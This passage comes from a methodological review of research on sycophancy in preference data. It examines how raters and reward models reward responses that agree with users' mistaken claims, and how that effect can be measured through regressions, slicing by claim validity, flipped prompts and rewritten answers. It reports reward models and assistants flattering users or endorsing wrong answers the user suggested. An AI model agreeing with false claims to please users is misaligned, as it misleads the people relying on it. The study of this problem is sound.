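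They also compared experts and non-experts who judged the same responses in another dataset, MultiPref. Experts rewarded verbosity somewhat less (0.30 and 0.32, against 0.37 for both sets of non-experts). The same comparison would be worth making for agreement with mistaken users, since expertise should reduce only the part of the reward for agreement that comes from rater error.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies the most thorough of the automatic methods to seven datasets. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 components, using only about four for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a component is strong and describes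 what distinguishes the responses. A second model tests whether the description fits other pairs, and the researchers discard it if it does not. Finally, they run a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the components, controlling for length.

These components predicted choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. In one dataset, Community Alignment, annotators had also written brief explanations of their choices. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the components active in the pair, compared with 33% for components chosen at random from the inactive ones.

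Preferences differed considerably between datasets. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised a response's win rate by 12 points. Reddit users preferred a critical stance. In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. A weight on agreement estimated from one dataset is therefore poor evidence about raters in general.

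Some datasets cannot be used to measure a particular preference because the two responses rarely differ in the relevant way. For example, if both responses nearly always go along with the user, a regression on their differences cannot show how raters feel about being contradicted. Even datasets on similarly contentious topics can vary in how their responses differ. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and the answers differ mainly in content. PRISM drew on 21 models, and its responses differ more in tone and in whether they engage with the question.

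Movva and colleagues also report a weight that is easy to misinterpret. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, apparently because annotators were penalising answers that strayed from the question. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

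An average can also conceal disagreement between raters. On average, annotators for Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Similarly, a modest average weight on agreement could mean that all raters like agreement mildly or that a few like it strongly.

The automatic methods are less useful than the older lists for telling error from taste. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate the choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, did the same. Those are the questions on which somebody could establish that a user is wrong. Movva and colleagues also embedded the responses without the prompt, so a component might pick up phrases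 such as "you're right" but could not detect agreement by comparing the response with the user's claim. Including the prompt did not improve the predictions, possibly because responses tend to repeat the relevant details.

Wedgwood and colleagues applied several such methods to 27,734 pairs, mainly to compare the choices of language models with those of people. Their results suggest that a list of describable features can leave out a lot. A language model could reliably describe 18 of the sparse autoencoder's 32 components, and these predicted the models' choices with scores of 0.61 to 0.66. Methods trained directly on those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their 32 components had a reliable description.

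### Predicting what a reward model will learn

Regression can show which features raters rewarded in a particular dataset, and roughly how strongly. A company that wants to know what its preference data will teach an assistant does not need to know why raters chose as they did because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that did not cause the raters' choices.

Knowing which features raters dislike can be enough to correct the training, even without knowing why they dislike them. In the Chatbot Arena data, Movva and colleagues found that users strongly disliked refusals, including refusals of toxic requests. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did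 not suffer. A company could try the same with agreement, but it would first have to find the pairs in which the user was wrong.

### A positive weight without a taste for agreement

The weight on agreement can be large even if no rater likes agreement. Suppose users are right in 80% of the pairs, and every pair contains one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. The raters want only the truth, and they pick the correct response 80% of the time, whether or not the user is right. The agreeing response then wins 80% of the pairs in which the user is right and 20% of the others, or 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% overall. An analyst who only counted wins would conclude that these raters favor agreement.

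With perfect truth labels, a regression would correct this impression. It would give truth a weight of 1.39, which is the log-odds of 80%, and agreement a weight of 0. But suppose that the labels are wrong 25% of the time, at random. Out of 100 pairs, the analyst now has the following:

| Label | User is in fact right | User is in fact wrong | Agreeing response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "User right" | 60 pairs | 5 pairs | 49 of 65 (75%) |
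| "User wrong" | 20 pairs | 15 pairs | 19 of 35 (54%) |

The agreeing response wins most of the pairs labelled "user wrong" because the user was right in more than half of them. In the first row, the agreeing response is also labelled true, so the two weights must add up to the log-odds of 49 wins to 16 losses, which is 1.12. In the second row, the agreeing response is labelled false, so the agreement weight minus the truth weight must equal the log-odds of 19 wins to 16 losses, which is 0.17. Solving gives weights of about 0.65 for agreement and about 0.47 for truth. Although the raters cared only about truth, agreement alone appears to raise a response's chance of winning to 66%, and truth alone to only 62%.

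A model can predict choices well and still contain this mistake. The faulty model would predict the agreeing response in every pair and be right 68% of the time, not far below the 71.3% that Sharma and colleagues report. Their accuracy shows that the labels help predict the choices, but the model could still give weight to the wrong features.

The direction of the distortion depends on how often users are right. If they were right in half of the pairs, the same faulty labels would reduce the weight on truth from 1.39 to 0.62 but leave the weight on agreement at 0. If they were right in only 20%, the weight on agreement would be −0.65, and raters would seem to prefer responses that contradict users. An analyst should therefore estimate the share of users who are right before interpreting the weight on agreement.

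An error rate of 25% is plausible. When Li and colleagues checked GPT-4-Turbo's work on a sample of 100 responses, they fully accepted its list of errors for 75. A flawed list does not always lead to a wrong truth label, since a list with one doubtful item may still show which of two responses is better. But the checkers were researchers without expertise in every topic, and they may have missed other mistakes.

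Random labelling errors can make a preference for truth look like a taste for agreement, but if experts relabel part of the sample, the analyst can estimate the error rate and correct for it. In the example, the analyst can recover the true rates of 80% and 20% from the win counts in the table and the figure of 25%. This works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the raters' choices, and GPT-4 and a human rater may well be misled by the same fluent paragraph about nail beds. In the extreme case, the labeller errs on exactly the pairs where the raters err. Every choice then matches its truth label, so the raters' errors don't show up in the regression at all.

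Even with perfect labels, the regression cannot separate a taste for agreement from misconceptions that raters share with users. Suppose that raters still pick the correct response 80% of the time when the user is right, but only 50% of the time when the user is wrong, because they tend to believe the same false things. Agreement and truth then each get a weight of 0.69, even though the raters have no taste for agreement. Relabeling all 15,000 pairs would not change the weight on agreement, because it comes from what the raters believed.

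## Splitting preference data by whether the user was right

A regression gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. To separate the two cases, the analyst judges whether each user claim is correct, scores how much each response agrees with it, and compares chosen and rejected responses separately for correct and incorrect claims.

### Grading claims and responses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded examples (18,060, 12,759 and 10,964 respectively). A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each claim one of seven labels:

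- Valid: accurate and well supported, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun.
- Partially valid: true up to a point, but missing an important qualification.
- Invalid: refuted by evidence, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.
- Unsupported: testable in principle, but without solid evidence, such as that turmeric cures arthritis.
- Contested: experts or reasonable people disagree, as they do about whether remote work is more productive.
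- Religious or value-based: a matter of faith or moral outlook, which evidence cannot settle.
- Unverifiable: about the user's own experience, such as a boss who shouted at them today.

The grader also scored each response on a scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). Omission means leaving out a concern that the response should have raised, so it counts as more agreeable than neutrality. In the fingernail example, the claim is invalid, so the agreeing response scores 6 and the correcting response scores 0 or 1.

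The main measure is a win–loss margin, which is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. Ties count toward neither share. A margin of zero means that raters chose both kinds of response equally often.

The grader matched human judges fairly well on whether a response agreed when it should not have. It gave the same verdict as the majority of three of the researchers on 92.0% of 299 responses, and as a panel of five experts on 92.9% of another 99. In all 24 disagreements in the first set, the grader marked the agreement as inappropriate and the majority did not. These percentages do not cover the validity labels or the 0 to 6 scores, on which the margins depend. When two other language models graded the same pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that the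 responses tied, in only 54 to 61% of cases.

### Small margins overall, large differences between slices

Chosen responses were more agreeable on average in all three datasets, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. With the other two graders, the margins ranged from about 7 to 10 points in the first two datasets and from 1.5 to 3.4 in the third.

Ties account for part of the difference. The two responses were equally agreeable in 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52% in Chatbot Arena and 70% in Community Alignment. Without ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The preference for the more agreeable response is therefore about equally strong in the first two datasets, despite their different margins, and weaker in the third even when ties are excluded.

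The researchers then divided the examples by validity and by subject. The table gives the margins they highlight, in percentage points.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
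| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's self-image | too few | too few | −7.7 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story that raters teach chatbots to flatter. The last row, which covers invalid moral or interpersonal claims, is the most relevant to telling rater error from taste. On these claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by the widest margin in the table, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

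That row needs some caution because a slice needed only a little over 100 comparisons to appear in the table. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance can move a margin by about 14 points in either direction. The +23.4 would still be positive after an error of that size, but +3.4 and −2.3 might not differ from zero. The examples also contained more than two claims on average. Each example took the validity label of its worst claim but could belong to several subjects, so the slice may include conversations in which the invalid claim was factual and the moral claim was reasonable.

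Invalid factual claims are the closest match to the fingernail example. Among the American annotators of Community Alignment, the researchers report a margin of +10.1 for these claims, compared with +3.4 for valid factual claims. This reverses the general pattern, but it rests on 375 comparisons, with a margin of error of at least 7 points.

### Penalties for agreeing and for objecting

The grader also flagged faulty responses that either agree with a claim that needs correction or strongly challenge a valid claim. Raters who care only about truth should avoid both. Raters with a taste for agreement should avoid the unwarranted challenge, which is wrong and disagreeable, but be more tolerant of the unwarranted agreement.

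The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' figures, using only pairs in which exactly one response had the fault.

| Dataset | Response with unwarranted agreement wins | Response without the unwarranted challenge wins |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won almost equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The crowdworkers may have had a mild taste for agreement, or they may have been unable to judge the claims and taken the user's word for them. In Chatbot Arena, whether the user was right clearly made a difference, but the two percentages are almost the same as the 75% and 54% in the earlier made-up example, where raters had no taste for agreement and a quarter of the validity labels were wrong.

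The two faults also differ in how easy they are to notice. A response can get the first flag just by leaving out a caveat, but it has to contradict the user forcefully to get the second, and some raters may have marked responses down for being forceful.

### Openness and stakes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had the grader judge how open each user seemed to disagreement. Openness was low if the user was defensive, wanted validation or treated the matter as settled, and high if the user invited criticism. Raters tended to favour agreement more strongly when openness was low, even if the user was right. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was +21.8 for low openness and +13.4 for high.

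Voters on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, so a defensive prompt presumably came from a defensive voter. That voter might enjoy agreement more, which is a matter of taste, or be more certain of the claim, which affects the choice through belief. In the same dataset, users with high openness asked whether they were wrong. When their claims were invalid, the margin was −3.5, so they showed no preference for being told they were right. Again, the reason may be either that they were less attached to the claim or that they were less convinced of it.

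The effect of stakes differed between datasets. Stakes here means the harm that would follow if the user was wrong and the chatbot agreed. From low to high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed between 1 and 2 in Community Alignment. Crowdworkers may take more care over a medical question than a trivial one, while people who ask medical questions may badly want reassurance. But these figures combine valid and invalid claims, so a different mix of the two at each level of stakes could also produce them.

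### Social sycophancy in preferred responses

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected responses for social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. They did not grade whether the user was right. GPT-4o marked each response for three behaviours: validation (expressing sympathy with the user's feelings or outlook), indirectness (suggesting instead of telling) and framing (accepting the assumptions behind the question).

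They first analysed about 1,400 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, most of them from PRISM. Preferred responses were validating 38% of the time and indirect 58% of the time, compared with 33% and 54% for rejected responses. These differences were small but statistically significant, while framing did not differ significantly. The same pattern held in 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, where 5% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected ones were validating, and 47% and 41% were indirect.

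Two large effects cancel out in the framing result for HH-RLHF. The dataset has one part for training assistants to be helpful and another for training them to be harmless. In the helpful part, 79% of preferred responses accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. In the harmless part, the figures were 31% and 49%, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the many refusals among the preferred responses. Preferences about indirectness were also opposite in the two parts. An average over a whole dataset can miss a strong preference even when every label is correct.

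The two studies are compatible but measure different things. Both find that preferred responses lean slightly towards the user on average, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that much of this lean is warranted. Cheng and colleagues would score "I'm sorry, that must be worrying, but nails don't grow after death" as validating, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues would score it as a challenge. In the choice model, a preference for this response would count as a preference for style, not a taste for agreement. Framing is the closest of the three behaviours to agreement with a claim. But accepting the premise of a sensible question is appropriate, and the scoring instructions do not include a check on whether the premise was sound.

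### Users, crowdworkers and annotators chosen for their values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters had different roles. Voters on Chatbot Arena are real users who pick the answer they like. HH-RLHF, as the researchers describe it, asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, which may have encouraged them to think about what a good answer should do.

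This could explain the results for invalid moral claims. Someone who has just described a quarrel to a chatbot has a stake in the verdict, a crowdworker playing that person has less of one, and an annotator asked about values may have none. The margins fall in the same order: +23.4, +3.4 and −2.3. But rater error would also produce this order if people are more often wrong about their own quarrels than about other people's.

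The comparison is observational, because nobody randomly assigned raters or conversations to the three datasets. The conversations differ. About 37% of the examples from Community Alignment touch on the user's self-image, compared with 10% of those from Chatbot Arena, which has more invalid claims and more users with low openness. The responses also differ, since the two in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models. Comparing the same category across datasets removes some of these differences, but an "invalid moral claim" may be a cruel remark in one dataset and a mistaken view of etiquette in another.

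Language does not seem to explain the weak preference in Community Alignment. When the researchers kept only its English examples, the overall margin was +0.7. To isolate the effect of the rater's role, researchers would have to show the same pairs to raters randomly assigned to each set of instructions. They would need a separate randomised comparison for the role of asker.

### Reweighting the slices

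Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers audit their preference data in this way and reweight it so that raters' preference for agreement is not concentrated in the subsets where users need correcting. But the researchers did not train a model on reweighted data, and two other papers give reasons to doubt that reweighting would be enough.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. In all three families, the chosen responses in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on a measure of sycophancy based on the model's own activations. Yet training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models had already reached at least 92% of their later score in the previous stage, when they learned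 to imitate example answers. These were small models, and many of the examples were written by more capable models that had themselves been trained on preferences, so preferences may have influenced the small models through those examples. Still, a model won't necessarily become noticeably more sycophantic when trained on a dataset whose chosen responses score higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones.

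*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes more of the problem to preference training, but its results are no more encouraging for reweighting. Training on a random 75,000 pairs, less than 30% of one large preference dataset, produced as much sycophancy as training on all of it. The paper concludes that the signal is spread thinly through the data and is hard to filter out. A filter that targets pairs in which raters rewarded agreement with a mistaken user might do better than random removal. But if ordinary pairs carry the signal too, correcting only the targeted pairs will leave most of it in place.

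### Whether raters could see the mistake

If the validity labels are right, a positive margin on invalid claims cannot come from warranted agreement, but it can still come entirely from rater error. The grader had to determine whether each claim was true, whereas the raters only had to choose a response, and many may not have known that the claim was false.

The problem is worst in Chatbot Arena, where the voter made the claim. People usually believe what they sincerely assert. Like the earlier rater who shared the user's belief, a voter who is 90% sure of their own claim picks the agreeing response 83% of the time, even with no taste for agreement and whether or not the claim is valid. Such voters would favour agreement in both halves of the data, just as voters with a taste for agreement would.

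Splitting the data further by how easily raters can see the error would help. An analyst could start with pairs in which one response agrees with an invalid claim and the other corrects it. The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues imply that Chatbot Arena alone has about 2,500 pairs in which only one response agrees when it should not, although in some of these the other response may not correct the user outright. New raters from the original pool would read the user's message and both responses, and estimate how likely the claim is to be true. They need to see both responses because a good correction can expose a mistake they would otherwise miss, and a fluent defence can hide one. The analyst would then sort the pairs by these estimates and count how often the original raters chose agreement.

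The table shows the choice model's predictions for β = 2 and no difference in style. The last column uses the physiologist's taste for agreement, 1.6.

| Chance that people give the false claim of being true | Agreeing choices, error alone | Agreeing choices, error and taste |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 14% | 45% |

Agreement becomes less popular in both columns as the mistake becomes easier to see, so a decline alone would not rule out a taste for agreement. The crossover point described earlier, at which raters split evenly between the two responses, is more useful because it is 50% if error is the only cause and 10% with the physiologist's taste. An analyst could estimate it from existing choices and the new estimates of belief, without knowing β in advance.

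Obvious and subtle mistakes may also differ in subject. A false belief about a capital city is easy to spot and hardly anyone minds being corrected on it, whereas a mistaken view of one's own marriage is hard to spot and painful to have corrected. If people have a stronger taste for agreement on personal matters, raters will choose the agreeing response more often on subtle mistakes because of their subject, not their subtlety. The analyst should therefore compare obvious and subtle mistakes within the same subject.

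The split works better for third-party raters than for askers. Strangers' estimates are a reasonable guide to what a crowdworker believed, but a poor guide to what the person who made the claim believed, because that person may not notice a mistake that is obvious to everyone else. On a site like Chatbot Arena, the analyst would have to ask voters at the time how sure they were. Some would turn out to have typed an obvious falsehood on purpose to test the models. Because these voters want a correction, including them would hide any taste for agreement among the rest.

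Style can shift the crossover point too. If agreeing responses also tend to be warmer or better written, raters with no taste for agreement will keep choosing them after they begin to doubt the claim. The analyst can control for labelled differences, but two responses written separately also differ in many unlabelled ways.

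## Changing only the user's view or only the agreement: counterfactual prompts and rewrites

Researchers can avoid some of the differences between separately written responses by building the comparison themselves. They can change the user's view in the prompt while keeping both responses fixed, or rewrite one response to agree more with the user while keeping the prompt fixed. Either method can be used with human raters or reward models. Reward models are much cheaper to test, but researchers learn less from them about why raters choose as they do.

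### Flipping the user's view

For a prompt flip, the researcher picks a question with a known answer and writes one response for each side. In the fingernail example, one response says that nails keep growing after death and the other says that they stop. Neither mentions the user, because "you're right" would make no sense when the user has given no opinion. The researcher then writes three versions of the prompt. In all three, the user asks whether nails grow after death. In one they add that they think so, in another they add that they think not, and in the third they give no opinion. Each rater sees one version, assigned at random, and chooses between the same two responses.

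The effect of interest is how much the log-odds of choosing the false response change when the user's view flips from "they stop" to "they grow". In the choice model used earlier, this is:

change in log-odds = 2τ + 2β(p₊ − p₋)

Here p₊ is the probability the rater assigns to the false response being correct when the user believes it, and p₋ is the same probability when the user believes the opposite. The taste for agreement counts twice because it favours the false response under one prompt and the true response under the other. This assumes that raters like agreement equally whether the user is right or wrong. The style term s cancels because the responses don't change, and a misconception that raters already held also cancels if it raises p₊ and p₋ equally. The remaining effect combines the taste for agreement with the rater's trust in what the user says.

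The table applies this to the unsure rater, the physiologist and the deferential rater, who has no taste for agreement but treats the user's word as evidence. As before, the deferential rater puts the false claim's chance of being true at 20%, raising it to 45% if the user believes the claim and lowering it to 7% if the user rejects it.

| Rater | User thinks nails grow | User states no view | User thinks nails stop |
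|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Deferential | 45% | 23% | 15% |
| Physiologist | 45% | 14% | 3% |

All three raters choose alike when the user believes the claim. Flipping the user's view identifies the unsure rater, whose choices don't depend on what the user believes. The flip doesn't tell the other two apart, because a stronger tendency to defer would also produce the physiologist's pattern.

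Removing the user's view from a prompt produces a smaller effect than flipping it, and changes more of the prompt. Flipping the view can change as little as one word, while removing it makes the prompt shorter and may make it read as a quiz question instead of a request from a person.

The design needs questions of fact, because their correct answers don't depend on the user's view. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward model counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature leaves its scores unchanged. Invariance to the user's view is a sensible aim for a factual question such as the one about fingernails. But if a user asking for a restaurant changes from loving fish to hating it, the better answer changes too, and a reward model whose scores stayed the same would be faulty.

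### Rewriting the response

In the other manipulation, the user's message stays the same, and a person or a language model rewrites a response to make it agree more with the user. Raters then choose between the two versions. If the added agreement doesn't affect their choices, they should pick each version half the time. The effect is the log-odds of choosing the version that agrees more.

What this comparison measures depends on how much the rewrite changes. Suppose the original response says that nails do not grow after death. One rewrite opens with "That's a very natural thing to think, and nails really do look longer", then gives the same correction. Both versions give the same verdict, so a rater's mistaken belief about nails should not affect the choice. But the rewrite still corrects the user, so a preference for it is a preference for style and belongs in s.

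Another rewrite tells the user that nails do keep growing. This changes the verdict, so a rater could prefer it because of τ or because they believe the claim. The original problem remains, though the responses differ in fewer ways. A rewrite that adds validation and drops only part of the correction falls between the two, and raters may disagree about whether it still tells the user that they are wrong.

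### Reward models and a suggested wrong answer

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of prompt changes in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five public reward models on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. For each model, they kept the questions on which the correct answer scored highest when the user expressed no view, then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer. The possible responses were bare statements of the form "The answer is X", which leaves little room for differences in style.

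When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models abandoned the correct one in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. Fein and colleagues point out that following the user's suggestion might be reasonable on the questions they filtered out.

The researchers also ran the test with the user suggesting the correct answer. Since every model had already answered these questions correctly, the suggestion should have left accuracy at 100%. The table shows how often each model failed in each case. The second column of figures and the difference are calculated from the researchers' results.

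| Reward model | Wrong after a wrong suggestion | Wrong after a correct suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 39.8% | 23.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 0.4% | 57.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 16.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 10.7% | 20.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 4.1% | 19.6 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, looks the most sycophantic on the first measure. But it also abandoned the correct answer in two-fifths of the cases where the user endorsed it, and a taste for agreement can't explain that. A likely explanation is that a weak model gets some questions right by chance, passes the filter, and then gets many of them wrong after any change to the prompt. In another test in the same paper, DeBERTa scored a correct solution to a maths problem above an incorrect one only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. On the difference between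 the two columns, DeBERTa is close to the Skywork models, while AllenAI-Llama-8B stands out.

The difference is also an imperfect measure, because a correct suggestion may preserve an answer that would otherwise have changed. A better control would add a sentence of similar length with no suggestion, such as "I came across this question yesterday".

The subject of the question also made a large difference. Skywork-Llama-8B followed a wrong suggestion in 11.7% of cases on one set of general questions and in 51.0% on school mathematics. A reward model's measured sycophancy rate therefore depends heavily on the questions used.

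Fein and colleagues also tested the models on questions they had originally got wrong. When the user suggested the correct answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to it in 70% to 96% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The model seems to follow users whether they are right or wrong. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by finding the average difference between a model's internal activations for agreeing and disagreeing answers, and deleting that component. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, on one benchmark, this reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced the rate of following correct ones from 57.0% to 16.8%. This method therefore did not separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement.

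A human rater who trusts users would show the same pattern, and so would one who enjoys agreement.

### Matched agreeing and correcting answers

Shapira and colleagues, who found that agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, instead kept the prompt fixed and generated two groups of answers to it. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A language model wrote 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user's stance without acknowledging that it could be wrong, and another 64 under an instruction to put factual accuracy first and correct the user if necessary.

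A reward model then scored all 128 answers. The mean reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, so a positive gap means the reward model scores agreement higher on average for that prompt. Averaging over 64 answers of each kind reduces the effect of any one unusually good or bad answer. Two models wrote the answers, and three reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored them. The share of prompts with a positive gap was similar for all three reward models. It was slightly higher when, instead of suggesting an answer, the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

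The reward gap does not isolate agreement, because on these questions the agreeing answer is also the false one. A reward model that has learned the myth about muscle will score the false answer higher whether or not the user believes it. To measure the part of the gap that depends on the user's view, researchers would have to recalculate the gap with that view removed and subtract the result. This is possible in principle, because the dataset includes a neutral version of each question. But many of the agreeing answers address the user's guess, which would read strangely if the user had not made one. Answers written for both prompts would have to state the claim without referring to the user, as in the test by Fein and colleagues.

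The two instructions may also produce answers that differ in style as well as verdict. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the encouraging manner of the agreeing answers may explain some of the gap, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Style could also bias the result in the other direction. In the muscle example, the agreeing answer is chatty and vague, saying the body "kind of" converts the tissue, while the correction is precise. A reward model that penalizes vagueness would give the agreeing answer a lower score for reasons unrelated to agreement.

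### Why a rewrite changes more than agreement

Editing one response to produce a second should leave fewer differences between them than writing the two separately. But a language model asked to make a response more agreeable rarely changes only the agreement. Validation takes extra words, so the response gets longer. The usual phrases of agreement are friendly, so it also gets warmer. And if the rewrite drops an objection or a "however", it sounds more confident.

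Of these, confidence makes it hardest to tell rater error from a taste for agreement. Raters miss more factual errors in assertive responses, so they may prefer a more confident rewrite because they missed its errors, and the researcher would mistake that preference for a taste for agreement.

Length alone can affect scores more than agreement does in many estimates. Fein and colleagues had a language model lengthen correct solutions to maths problems from about 171 words to 477 on average. The reward model DeBERTa scored the short solutions above incorrect ones 49.5% of the time, and the long solutions 83.7% of the time. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. If the agreeable version is also the longer one, its extra length could make one reward model look sycophantic and another look biased against agreement.

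Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a way to cancel some of these unwanted changes. In their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, a language model first rewrites the response to add the feature under study, then rewrites the result to remove it. The researcher compares the two rewrites and ignores the original.

Suppose that agreement raises a response's score by 0.2, and that rewriting by a language model adds another 0.5 because the model tidies the grammar. Comparing the original with the agreeable rewrite would give an effect of 0.7, most of it due to the tidying. The twice-rewritten response has also been tidied, so comparing it with the agreeable rewrite gives 0.2. Researchers don't need to measure the effect of rewriting separately, as long as rewriting in either direction adds the same amount on average.

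Rewriting a response twice does not cancel changes that are added and removed along with agreement. For example, if the validating sentences add 20 words and the second rewrite removes them, the agreeable version is still longer. If the reward model gives 0.1 for those words, an estimate of 0.3 includes 0.1 for length. The same problem arises with warmth if the second rewrite removes it along with the validation.

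To separate warmth from agreement, a researcher could write four versions of each response, combining a warm or neutral tone with agreement or correction. If warm agreement beats warm correction by as much as neutral agreement beats neutral correction, the effect of agreement does not depend on tone. A rewrite that adds irrelevant but pleasant sentences could control for length. Neither precaution gives a single "true" effect of agreement. *RATE* notes that changing the instruction changes which attribute the rewrite modifies, so "validate the user's perspective" and "accept the user's claim" are different treatments and may have different effects.

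### Agreeable rewrites judged by models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this double rewriting to compare people with models. They generated 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to be more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it. It then rewrote the agreeable version to remove any text meant to please the user. The two rewrites formed the final pair.

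The second instruction does not exactly reverse the first, because the second rewrite would also remove any ordinary courtesy in the original answer. The comparison is therefore between a fairly agreeable answer and one with as little agreeableness as GPT-4o could produce.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored both versions in each pair. Three general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose the better answer. Three people recruited online also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers call the share of pairs in which the more agreeable version won the skew, and the share in which a model disagreed with the human majority the miscalibration rate.

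People chose the more agreeable version about 50% of the time, while the general-purpose models chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models were much closer to people, with a rate that was if anything slightly lower. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, so they chose the agreeable version on different questions than people did, even though the overall rates were similar.

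The human votes were so inconsistent that this disagreement means little. On the 85 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and fully split votes, the winning side received an average of 74.1% of the votes. Three people voting by coin flip would average 75%. If the human majority on a pair is close to random, even a perfect model of human preferences would often disagree with it.

The result of about 50% does not prove that people are indifferent to agreement. If half of the raters liked it and half disliked it, the even split and the inconsistency would look the same. Each person could judge at most three pairs, too few to establish individual tastes. With 100 pairs, random variation could also move the human rate by about ten points in either direction. The regression by Sharma and colleagues implied that matching the user's views raises a response's chance of being preferred to about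 56%, and this experiment could easily miss an effect of that size.

The conditions may also have discouraged a taste for agreement. The participants were third-party raters judging opinions that a language model had invented, such as that modern art is lazy, so they had nothing to gain from seeing those opinions affirmed. They also had to justify each choice in writing, and the instructions warned that careless submissions would not be accepted. Raters who preferred a response because it was flattering may have found it hard to give that as their reason, whereas ordinary users can click a thumbs-up without giving one.

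Because these questions have no ground truth, the experiment provides little evidence about rater error. It measures whether people like a more validating answer to a question of opinion, not whether they would choose a false answer because it agrees with a mistaken user. It does give a reason not to replace human raters with language models in such research. A study that used GPT-4o as its judge would have found a strong preference for agreement that the human participants did not share.

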